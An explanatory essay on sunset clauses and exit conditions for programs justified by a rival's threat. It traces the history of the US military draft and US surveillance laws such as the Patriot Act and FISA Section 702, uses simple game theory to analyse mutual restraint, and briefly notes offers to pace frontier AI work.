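# Sunset clauses and exit conditions for programs justified by a rival's threat

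## What an exit condition is and what it must settle

An exit condition is a stated date, event or finding on which a program is due to end. Governments attach exit conditions to measures they would struggle to defend as permanent, such as conscription, wider surveillance powers and new weapons, and AI companies have recently attached them to their own work. Both often justify the program by arguing that a hostile state or a less careful competitor is doing something dangerous, and that the program must respond until the danger passes.

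A program justified by a rival's threat has no natural end. A bridge project ends when the bridge opens, but a defence against a rival ends when somebody decides that the rival no longer matters. The people best placed to decide this usually run the program. They hold the intelligence and brief the legislature, and their budgets depend on the answer. Even officials acting in good faith have reason to wait. One who declares the danger over too early is blamed for whatever follows, while one who declares it over too late is seldom criticized, even though the public loses some money and perhaps some liberty.

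Alexander Hamilton raised this difficulty in December 1787, when he was defending the draft US Constitution against critics who wanted it to forbid standing armies in peacetime. In *The Federalist 25*, he considered a softer rule that would let the government keep an army for as long as the danger that had called for it lasted. "Who shall judge of the continuance of the danger?" he asked. It would have to be the national government, which had raised the army, so the rule would restrain nobody. A government that wanted to keep its troops could always point to Indian hostilities instigated by Spain or Britain. It could even provoke a foreign power and then appease it with timely concessions.

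### Three designs

The simplest exit condition is a sunset clause, under which a law or power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the usual arrangement, since legislation ordinarily stays in force until somebody repeals it (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, 2022). When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005.

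Expiry dates also help governments win votes from opponents who would never accept a permanent power but will sometimes accept a temporary one. Molloy and colleagues describe governments using sunset clauses this way, but conclude that the clauses have often failed either to keep contested powers temporary or to bring about a serious review. That conclusion is based on selected terrorism and COVID-19 laws, so "often" is a judgement rather than a count.

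A conditional commitment is a promise to do something, such as stop a program, only if a stated condition is met. For example, a state building missile defences against one country might promise to halt the work if that country gives up its missiles. The other country need not have agreed to anything.

Reciprocal restraint means holding back for as long as a rival also holds back. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each refrained from nuclear tests while the others refrained. Such a stop is never quite final, because each side may resume if another does. The designs can also be combined. For example, the 2026 offers to slow work on frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) if competitors do the same are conditional commitments to begin reciprocal restraint. Deliberately slowing frontier AI's improvement without stopping it is called pacing.

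### Trigger, judge, default and restart

Every exit condition must specify what triggers it, who decides whether that has happened, what follows if nobody acts, and on what terms the program may restart. Whoever runs the program will decide anything the condition leaves open.

The trigger is the fact that brings the exit condition into effect. A date is easy to recognise but has no connection with what the rival is doing. A peace treaty is nearly as easy to recognise and follows the danger more closely, though it may never be signed. A finding that "the threat has receded" follows the danger most closely, at least on paper, but is the easiest to dispute.

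That makes it important who the judge is, meaning the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) depended on who that was. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a country with which the United States is in a declared war. Ludecke was a German who had escaped from a Nazi concentration camp in 1934. The government arrested him on 8 December 1941 and later interned him. In January 1946, eight months after Germany's surrender, it ordered him out of the country. He argued that the power had ended with the fighting.

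The Court disagreed, in a ruling that another 530 people under removal orders were awaiting. "War does not cease with a cease-fire order," Justice Frankfurter wrote for the majority. Ending a war is a political act, which can be done by treaty, statute or presidential proclamation. No such act had ended the war with Germany, and the president had proclaimed that it continued. In a footnote, the Court said that Congress can make a law expire on "a day certain or a defined event", but that tying the law to the existence of a war leaves the political branches to say when the war is over. The president, who held the removal power, was therefore among those who decided when it ended.

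The default is whether the program lapses or continues if nobody acts. It can matter more than the wording of the trigger, because legislatures find it much easier to do nothing than to act. The default determines who has to assemble a majority: supporters if the program will otherwise lapse, or opponents if it will otherwise continue. Opponents may also have to override a presidential veto.

Restart terms often determine whether a government will agree to stop at all. Objecting to a ban on raising troops in peacetime, Hamilton wrote, "We must receive the blow before we could even prepare to return it." A government that still fears its rival will raise the same objection to any stop it cannot reverse. Terms that let it resume if the rival does, perhaps after a period of notice, ease part of that fear. But a side that may resume on mere suspicion has promised very little. Staff also disperse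 and test sites decay after a stop, so a side that could restart within weeks gives up less by stopping than one that would need years.

### Expiry dates in the eighteenth century

English statutes contained expiry dates by 1500, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), a short history of sunset clauses. From 1689, Parliament put an expiry date in every act that suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. The acts passed up to 1777 lasted five months on average.

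Parliament controlled the army through annual funding bills, which it passed from the late seventeenth century. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* identifies this practice as a root of the American rule. The US Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies but limits each appropriation for them to two years. Elbridge Gerry, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, saw no reason to allow two years instead of one. When critics cited the British example, Madison replied in *Federalist, no. 41* that Parliament chose to limit itself to one year and could stop doing so, whereas Congress could not exceed two.

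In *The Federalist 26*, Hamilton argues that a two-year limit on army funding can restrain a peacetime army in a way that a ban could not. At least once every two years, Congress must decide whether to keep an army "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". If there is no majority for keeping it, the funding ends, even if nobody has found that the danger has passed. Hamilton expected the opposition party to scrutinize the decision because military spending would always make a good subject for speeches.

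The limit did not prevent a permanent army, but it did preserve a recurring vote. *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* (Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell, 2026) credits Congress's refusal of funds with helping to end the Vietnam War. But the limit's reach has shrunk. The executive branch reads the Army Clause as allowing longer-term money for military equipment and supplies (Congressional Research Service, *The Army Clause, Part 3*). Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) traces the decline to a Solicitor General's opinion of 1904 and calls the guarantee "largely theoretical", citing a recent four-year funding package for the military and immigration enforcement.

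A bill introduced in 2026 would go further by automatically funding any agency that Congress failed to fund on time, in repeated 14-day periods, until Congress acted. Lawrence and colleagues argue that the Constitution forbids this for the army. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took the opposite view of a similar plan in the 1980s because each automatic renewal would count as a new appropriation. Whoever is right about the law, the bill would make funding continue by default instead of lapsing, without changing the two-year wording.

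In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years. He began from the premise that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next, and then calculated how long a generation lasts. Using the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. At any moment it would contain 348,417 people over the age of 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. By then the majority that had made a law would be gone, and enforcing it any longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

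Later in the letter, Jefferson makes a more useful argument that does not depend on the arithmetic. He says that a generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a majority from repealing a law. With an expiry date, the law's supporters must overcome those obstacles to renew it.

In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, Madison drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Obstacles in the legislature may make lapse a good guard against oppression, but they also make it likely that a law on which everybody relies will expire because the legislature fails to renew it. Property rights that depend on such laws would end with them. Each deadline would set off a violent struggle between those who wanted to restore the old terms and those who wanted new ones, and property would lose value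 as the date approached. Madison preferred to treat silence as consent, though he granted that expiry might be useful in particular cases. The disagreement is about how much harm an accidental ending would do. Lapse is the safer default where a legislature can quickly undo the mistake, but defenders of a program aimed at a rival will nearly always say that it could not do so in their case.

In the summer of 1798, with the country close to war with France, the Federalist majority in Congress passed a group of laws against foreigners and critics. One of them, the Sedition Act, made it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government, Congress or the president, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. Section 4 kept the act in force until 3 March 1801 "and no longer". Because the trigger was a date, nobody had to decide whether the exit condition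 had been met, and the act would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

The law expired on schedule, but only narrowly. Early in 1801 the Federalists tried to re-enact it and lost in the House by 53 votes to 49, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federalists and the Sedition Act* recounts. None of the three main arguments for renewal that the post lists concerned France. By then, supporters were defending the law on its general merits. The expiry date fell on the last day of John Adams's presidency, so the Federalists may have chosen it to keep an opponent from using the law. Their attempt at renewal counts against that reading, unless, as the post allows, some of it was posturing.

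Eight days before the Sedition Act, the same Congress had passed the Alien Enemies Act, the law later used against Ludecke, without an expiry date (Michigan Public, 2025). Fear of France produced both laws, but the Sedition Act lasted less than three years, while the Alien Enemies Act is still in force after 228. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, although the United States was not at war with Venezuela. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the main appeal as moot without ruling on whether the president had acted lawfully. Vladeck, a law professor who has followed the litigation, observes that the government has removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025, but that nothing now stops a later administration from trying again.

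### Stopping if the other side stops

A government can set an expiry date on its own, but a pledge to stop if a rival stops depends on both governments. Madison described this problem in 1788. He argued that a constitution could prudently limit its own nation's forces only if it could also limit those of other nations. Charles VII of France had introduced a peacetime army in the fifteenth century, and the rest of Europe had followed. Madison thought that if every nation except France now disbanded its peacetime army, a single monarchy might come to rule the whole continent.

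Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to state the problem. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to stop or continue a program. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one side, with higher numbers better. The other side faces the same table.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. Let *p* be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping then yields 4*p* on average, and continuing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed two thirds.

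The threshold is above one half because a side loses more by stopping alone than by continuing alone. If it stops while its rival continues, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2, whereas if it continues while its rival stops, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than twice as likely to stop as to continue. If each side thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will stop, both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had stopped.

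Verification, which lets one side check what the other is doing, can help by raising *p*, and restart terms can help by lowering the threshold. Suppose a side that has stopped alone can notice this and resume soon enough to end up with 1 instead of 0. The expected value of stopping is then 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold for *p* falls from two thirds to one half.

If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, because a lone lead would be worth more than mutual safety, continuing has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Stopping would do better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a side that is certain its rival will stop gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Reassurance can lead both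 sides to stop in an assurance game, but in a single round of this game it doesn't change either side's best choice.

A pledge can still hold if the contest goes on for many rounds and each side can detect cheating and respond to it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and a side that catches its rival continuing its program resumes its own for good. If both sides keep the pledge, each can expect 20 points in total. A cheater gets 5 points a round until the rival finds out and 2 a round after that. Cheating is worth 13 points if discovery takes one round and 18.9 if it takes four, both less than the 20 from keeping the pledge. If discovery takes five rounds, cheating is worth 20.1 points and the pledge fails.

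The threat of a response therefore deters only if detection is fast enough and there are later rounds in which to respond. If one side could win outright in a few undetected rounds, the threat deters nobody. Each side also cannot see how much the other values a lone lead. A rival that values it at 5 has good reason to talk as though it valued it at 3, since it gains most if its opponent believes this and stops.

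## The American military draft, 1940–1973

Between 1940 and 1973 the US Congress repeatedly gave the president power to draft men, and each time it set a date for that power to expire. Supporters first cited the threat from Germany and Japan, and later the threat from the Soviet Union. The draft ended in 1947, after Germany and Japan had surrendered, but returned 15 months later. It ended again in 1973, while the Soviet Union was still a heavily armed rival, and has not come back.

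### Twelve months that became thirty

Congress first authorized a peacetime draft in September 1940. Senator Arthur Vandenberg objected that the bill tore up 150 years of tradition, and the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970) later quoted his speech when it argued for ending the draft. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Congress limited draftees' service to 12 months because much of the public was also hostile to the draft. Under the *Selective Training and Service Act* (1940), the president could keep men longer only if Congress declared "that the national interest is imperiled". The power to draft new men would expire on 15 May 1945.

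Congress used the exception within a year. By July 1941 the Army had 600,000 draftees. Roosevelt warned in his *Call for Selective Training & Service Act Extension* (1941) that they and the National Guardsmen would have to go home after their 12 months unless Congress acted. Hamilton Fish, who led the House opponents of intervention, called the extension plan part of a "gigantic conspiracy" to take the country into foreign wars (*Fish Called Draft Extension Plan a 'Conspiracy for War'*, The Pittsburgh Press, 1941).

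The Senate approved the extension by 45 votes to 30 on 7 August. Five days later the House passed it by 203 to 202, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The Senate then accepted the House's amendments by 36 to 19, the same newspaper reported in *Draft Extension Approved and Sent to White House* (1941). Roosevelt could now hold soldiers for 18 months beyond their original terms. In return, soldiers got an extra $10 a month after their first 12 months of service.

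In this vote, the House was deciding whether the Army could keep the men it had already trained. People sometimes remember it as the vote that saved the draft, but the power to draft new men was not due to expire for almost four more years.

The 12-month limit was strict on paper. Draftees were to be released after a year unless Congress, not the president, judged that the danger justified an exception. Yet Congress extended their service before the first draftees had finished their year. They had some warning, since the exception was in the law from the start, and Roosevelt had to win a public vote in Congress that he nearly lost. The danger was also real. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than four months after that vote, and on 18 December the Senate voted 79 to 2 to extend liability for service. Congress then kept men in uniform until the war ended.

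### The ending of 1947

President Truman signed a renewal of the draft on 9 May 1945, the day after the Allies celebrated victory in Europe and six days before the draft was due to expire. In his signing statement, held by the Truman Library, he called the renewal a "compelling necessity" because of the war against Japan. He signed reluctantly, because Congress had used the renewal to restrict how the War and Navy Departments managed their forces.

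By the spring of 1946 Japan had surrendered as well, and the draft was due to end on 15 May. The administration asked for another year. On 26 March the Senate Military Affairs Committee split 8 to 8 over an extension of just six weeks. The newspaper columnist Benedict reported in *Compromise on the draft* (1946) that trouble with the Soviet Union had strengthened support for continuing the draft, which Congress had created against earlier rivals.

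The House was determined not to draft teenagers, according to Time, and Congress at first extended the draft only to 1 July. It then renewed the draft until 31 March 1947, when the main service provisions expired (U.S. Code notes, 2009).

The armed forces soon complained that they could not find enough volunteers. The President's Commission suspected that this was partly because the Army had cut its own recruiting budget by 23 per cent. Truman wanted universal military training, but in June 1948, as tension with the Soviet Union grew, Congress rejected it and brought back the draft. Under the new law, men aged 18 to 26 had to register and could face 21 months of service, according to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *1960s Draft Notice*. The Army drafted only about 30,000 men in the first two years, and in 1949 it was turning away volunteers who had dependents.

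The draft grew during the Korean War, for which Truman also proclaimed a national emergency. The military drafted over 1.5 million men during the war, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Congress extended the 1948 law when the fighting began, and in 1951 it continued the draft for four years. The President's Commission regarded this as the step that made the draft a permanent part of military recruitment, though the law still had an expiry date.

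### Four years at a time

Congress renewed the draft for four years in 1955, 1959, 1963 and 1967. The House approved the first two renewals by 394 votes to 4 and 381 to 20, according to Voteview's roll calls. The Harvard Crimson's *Proposal to Lower Age of Draft* reported a House vote of 387 to 3 in 1963. The House had spent two afternoons on hearings and two hours on debate, and the Senate approved the bill the same week after a brief discussion.

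Those details of the 1963 debate come from *Congress and the Draft*, a Crimson editorial that complained about the hurry. Representative Roman Pucinski had proposed lowering the maximum draft age from 26 to 21, so that older men could plan their lives and employers would train them. The House rejected the idea by voice vote. The editorial still took for granted that "the draft is necessary".

The lack of controversy was probably due in good part to how few men were drafted. According to the President's Commission, the armed forces drafted only 5,000 to 10,000 men a month in 1964–65, and deferments and exemptions protected most of the rest. The law therefore placed little burden on the average voter, and in most states men under 21 could not vote until 1971.

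The timing of the votes also helped the draft survive. General Lewis Hershey, who ran the Selective Service System, the draft agency, had a stake in renewal. In May 1953, shortly before the Korean armistice, he told his state directors to do everything they could to keep the system alive, according to The Delaware Gazette. The Harvard Crimson's *Draft Debate* (1966) quotes him as hoping, when Congress took up the 1955 bill, that it "expires on a year not divisible by two". Congressional elections fall in even years, and the renewals expired in 1959, 1963, 1967 and 1971. Hamilton had expected regular votes on the army to make legislators answer to their constituents, but none of these deadlines fell in an election year.

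By 1967, low draft numbers could no longer explain why Congress kept renewing the draft. The Vietnam War had raised monthly draft calls to between 20,000 and 30,000, and the average age of the men called had fallen from almost 23 to 19. Even so, the Senate passed a four-year renewal by 70 votes to 2 and the House by 362 to 9. Senator Mark Hatfield's proposal to renew for two years instead of four lost by 67 votes to 13. With troops fighting in Vietnam, few members would vote to cut off the supply of men, whatever they thought of the war.

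The deadline gave critics an occasion to ask for changes. A commission under Burke Marshall, a former assistant attorney general, had recommended choosing men by lottery, calling the youngest first and abolishing student deferments. The Harvard Crimson's *LBJ Signs Draft Law* reports that Congress rejected most of this. The final text tightened the rules on conscientious objection and required Congress to approve any lottery. The Senate passed it 72 to 23, with far more opposition than the bill had met a month earlier.

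### Why the last expiry held

Richard Nixon promised during his 1968 campaign to end the draft. He had become interested in a volunteer force while out of office, and he also thought that ending conscription would weaken the antiwar movement, according to *How Conscription Ended Fifty Years Ago*, in the libertarian outlet Mises Wire. In March 1969 he appointed a presidential commission, usually known as the Gates Commission after its chairman, the former defence secretary Thomas Gates. Its 15 members included the economists Milton Friedman and Alan Greenspan and two former Supreme Allied Commanders in Europe.

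Nixon largely settled the direction of the commission's answer by telling it to produce a plan for "eliminating conscription", but the members report that they were divided at first. Their report of February 1970 unanimously favoured a volunteer force. Roy Wilkins missed the last meetings through illness and did not sign, but he endorsed the basic idea.

The commission first had to show that enough men would volunteer. Its main example was a force of 2.5 million, slightly smaller than before Vietnam. With a draft, that force would need 440,000 new enlisted men a year. Volunteers stay longer, so a volunteer force of the same strength would need only 325,000. About 250,000 of the men already joining each year would have done so without a draft. The military therefore had to attract about 75,000 more a year, out of some 1.5 million eligible men turning 19. The commission proposed to do this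 mainly by raising average basic pay in the first two years of service from $180 a month to $315.

The commission's full program would add $3.3 billion to the 1971 budget, or $2.7 billion after the Treasury recovered some of the money in income tax. The commission argued that the real cost to the country would still fall, because the draft hid part of what the army cost. A man forced to serve for less than it would have taken to recruit him was paying the difference as a tax. Before Vietnam, draftees and men who enlisted only because of the draft lost $1.5 billion a year in earnings, at 1969 pay levels. The government would have had to pay them another $500 million to make them willing to serve. The total of $2 billion came to about $3,600 a man, or 48 per cent of what he could have earned as a civilian.

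Higher military pay would move this burden from a few young men to taxpayers in general. The country would also save on training, because fewer men would leave each year. By the same argument, the draft had been so easy to renew because it let the majority put a large share of the cost of defence on a minority.

None of this depended on the Soviet threat having receded, because the commission was proposing another way to raise the same army. It did not try to judge how large a force the country needed, and accepted planning estimates of 2 to 3 million men.

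One objection to ending the draft was that volunteers might be too few in a crisis. The commission answered that reserves could respond much faster than untrained draftees, who would need months of preparation. It also recommended a standby draft, which Congress could activate by joint resolution at the president's request. The president could already increase draft calls on his own authority, but under the proposal he would have to win a public debate before drafting men for a war. The standby draft thus made it less risky to end conscription and made presidents more accountable for restarting it.

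The commission thought that a volunteer force was possible by 1 July 1971, just as the existing draft authority was due to expire. Nixon asked for two more years instead. On 31 March 1971 the House voted 331 to 62 against an amendment to strike out the extension. The Senate took longer, so the power to draft lapsed at the start of July, and Nixon did not sign the two-year renewal until 28 September.

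By the time that renewal ran out, the United States was leaving Vietnam and needed far fewer men, as participants recall in the Nixon Foundation's *Nixon Ends the Draft* (2012). The administration stopped drafting on 27 January 1973. It did not ask Congress for another extension, and the power to induct men ended after 1 July.

The draft ended on schedule in 1973, although no one had determined that the Soviet threat used to justify it was gone. Relations with Moscow had improved, which may have made it easier to let the draft expire, but the government still maintained a large army with the Soviet Union in mind. By then, Vietnam had made the draft unpopular, and the Pentagon had another way to recruit. A sunset clause can thus end a program for reasons that have little to do with the rival's threat.

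The expiry date still made a difference. The draft would lapse in 1973 if Congress did nothing. Congress might not have repealed a permanent law, since a large majority of the House had voted to keep the draft only two years earlier. Each previous time the 1948 law came up for renewal, the administration had wanted an extension and got it. Once a president wanted the draft to end, he needed no new legislation.

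The volunteer force had a difficult first decade, partly because its cost now appeared in the budget. RAND's *50 Years Without the Draft* (2023) recounts that Congress set up a commission in November 1973 to study the "substantial increase" in manpower costs. The commission reported in 1976 that no immediate action could reduce them much. The Ford administration looked for savings, including in recruiting. By the late 1970s, congressional hearings on the volunteer force had become contentious. Congress did not bring back the draft, which would now have required a majority to pass a new law.

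### Registration after the draft

Only the power to induct men expired in 1973. The duty to register had no expiry date, so presidents could suspend or restore it by proclamation. President Ford suspended registration in 1975, and President Carter restored it in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 18 years after the power to induct expired. Registration has continued for the 35 years since.

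Congress has since moved to make registration harder to avoid. A defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 requires the Selective Service System to register men aged 18 to 25 automatically from December 2026, using data from other federal agencies. Congress would have to amend the law again to revive the draft, according to Mountain Citizen's *Auto Selective Service registration set to begin by December 2026*. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby, calls the change "entrenchment" in *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026) and urges Congress to repeal the whole system.

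The agency sent proposed rules to the White House in March 2026 and withdrew them on 23 July without explanation. Edward Hasbrouck, a committed opponent of registration who went to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to it, guesses in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026) that the White House feared drawing attention to the draft during an unpopular war with Iran. As of 27 November, about three weeks before the deadline, the agency had published no details of the new system, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from the San Diego anti-draft group COMD.

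## Surveillance laws with expiry dates since 2001

The draft laws were a response to hostile states, which can surrender, sign treaties or collapse. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States was fighting al-Qaeda, a terrorist organisation with no government that could bind its followers to a peace. Nobody could name an event that would prove the danger was over, so Congress gave some of the new surveillance powers expiry dates instead. The United States also could not agree to mutual limits on surveillance, because al-Qaeda had no surveillance program to give up.

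US surveillance laws are the best-studied test of sunset clauses. Congress has faced expiry dates on these powers more than a dozen times in 25 years. It has renewed some powers unchanged, renewed some with new limits, made some permanent and let others lapse. Legal scholars disagree about whether the expiry dates did any good.

### The Patriot Act's temporary powers

The argument over the Patriot Act's expiry dates came to be mostly about three powers. All three amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which a special court approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) sets out their history.

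Until 2001, the government could use FISA to demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and vehicle rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let it demand "any tangible thing" from anyone, as long as it told the court that the material was for a terrorism or intelligence investigation. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones.

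Congress added the third power, known as the lone-wolf provision, in 2004. It let the court approve surveillance of a foreigner suspected of international terrorism without evidence of a link to any group. Congress was responding to the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents had detained in August 2001 on suspicion of planning an attack with airliners. The FBI never asked the court for permission to search his laptop because it thought it could not show that he was working for a foreign power.

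All three powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress passed a full renewal in March 2006. It made most of the Patriot Act's other temporary sections permanent but gave these three a new expiry date at the end of 2009. The renewal also required the government to give the court facts showing that the records it wanted were relevant, and it let companies challenge a demand for records. Agents using a roving wiretap now had to tell the court within ten days when they moved it to a new phone or place.

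In 2006 officials began using Section 215 to collect records of domestic phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Few people outside the government knew that officials were reading the law this way. While the program was still secret, Congress moved the expiry date four times, to February 2010, February 2011, May 2011 and then June 2015. The first extension, a clause in a defence spending act, also covered the lone-wolf power, even though the Justice Department had acknowledged in September 2009, three months before the act passed, that investigators had never used it.

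The 2015 renewal was different because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed the phone program to the press in 2013. Congress could not agree on a renewal in time, and all three powers expired on 1 June 2015. A day later, Congress restored them until December 2019 in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. Each demand now had to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a device. The government could no longer ask for everything held by one phone company or from one postcode.

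The replacement for the phone program worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. In November 2019 Congress postponed the expiry date by three months, to March 2020, in a stopgap spending law. The House then passed a renewal that would have ended the call-records power, and the Senate passed a different version in May 2020, after the deadline. President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

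The powers had lapsed on 15 March 2020, while Congress was busy with the pandemic. A law firm's newsletter, *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), called the lapse "a surprising turn", because the government had for years described the powers as critical.

FISA's wording on these points reverted to what it had been on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law. But the law had a savings clause, which keeps an expired power in force for certain cases. According to Liu, the government could keep using the three powers in any investigation that had begun before the expiry date, and for any offence committed before it. An investigation of a terrorist group can stay open for years, so the powers were left to fade out gradually.

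### Section 702 from 2008 to 2024

A larger program has had its own series of expiry dates. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected international communications without going through FISA, on the theory that the president did not need the FISA court's permission. After the press exposed this in 2005, the administration asked the court to authorize the collection. In May 2007 the court insisted on approving each target. The administration told Congress that this caused an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a stopgap due to expire after 180 days. It lapsed in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with Section 702 of FISA, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts.

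Section 702 let the agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, and required American communications companies to help. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the court a certification setting out the procedures for choosing targets and handling what was collected. The court could approve the certification for up to a year, but it did not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net.

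When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the data for a named American without a warrant, and nearly every renewal fight has been about those searches.

Congress first renewed Section 702 in December 2012, for five years and without significant changes. Snowden's disclosures came six months later. The next renewal, in January 2018, required formal rules for searching the data and limited what the FBI could do with it in ordinary criminal cases. It also restricted the collection of messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one, though the agencies could resume that collection after notifying Congress and waiting 30 days.

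In December 2023 Congress put a four-month extension of FISA Section 702 in the annual defence bill. The House passed a longer renewal by 273 votes to 147 the following April, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The Senate approved it shortly after Section 702 had expired at midnight. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* notes that the renewal's two-year term was the shortest up to then.

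The 2024 renewal both restricted the program and expanded it. FBI staff now needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching the data for an American, plus a written statement of the facts that justified the search. Searches for a politician or a news organisation needed the deputy director's approval. Congress also banned the collection of messages that only mention a target. But it let the agencies search the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States, demand help from more kinds of companies, and gather intelligence on the international drug trade, including people who finance cocaine shipments. Supporters had first defended the program in 2008 mainly as a protection against terrorists.

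Before the vote, the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants searches for Americans to require a judge's approval, dismissed the bill in a briefing titled *RISAA: 56 "Reforms" that Preserve the Status Quo*. But the FBI's own figures suggest that something did change. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. The law can account for only part of the drop, because it largely codified approval procedures that the FBI already had. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to adopt and enforce them.

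### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republicans worried about privacy helped defeat a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, WYSU (2026) reported, and Congress extended it by only ten days. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate did not take up the bill before the deadline, and on 30 April both chambers moved the expiry date to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

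By early June a three-year deal without a warrant requirement looked possible. Then President Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing finance official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was the president's choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

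CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined Democrats on 5 June to block an extension of Section 702 in the Senate. On 11 June the House failed to pass a bill that would have moved the expiry date to 2 July, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Members then left for a recess, and Section 702 expired the following night.

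Congress had split over warrants and then over whether it could trust the head of the intelligence agencies, but nobody had concluded that the foreign threats had shrunk.

The surveillance continued past the April 2026 deadline. The court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the 2008 law keeps such orders in force until they expire. Companies must still comply, and can face fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse. A company might challenge that in court, but the government has a precedent. After the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008, the court read a similar clause as keeping existing orders in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

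Surveillance under the certification can therefore continue for about nine months after the June expiry, until 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be impractical for 350,000 people.

On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an order would probably face a legal challenge. If the order survived, the lapse would have removed Congress's rules for the program but left much of the surveillance in place, which is close to the situation before 2007.

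In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to restore it before the new Congress begins in January. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, and Baratta (2026) expects the new majority to insist on reforms, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

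One plan is to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. According to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of 27 groups objected because members of Congress would then have no separate vote on the renewal. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's experience with such laws goes back further. On 21 November 1974, bombs attributed to the Irish Republican Army killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. Within eight days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which allowed police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and ministers to bar people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian.

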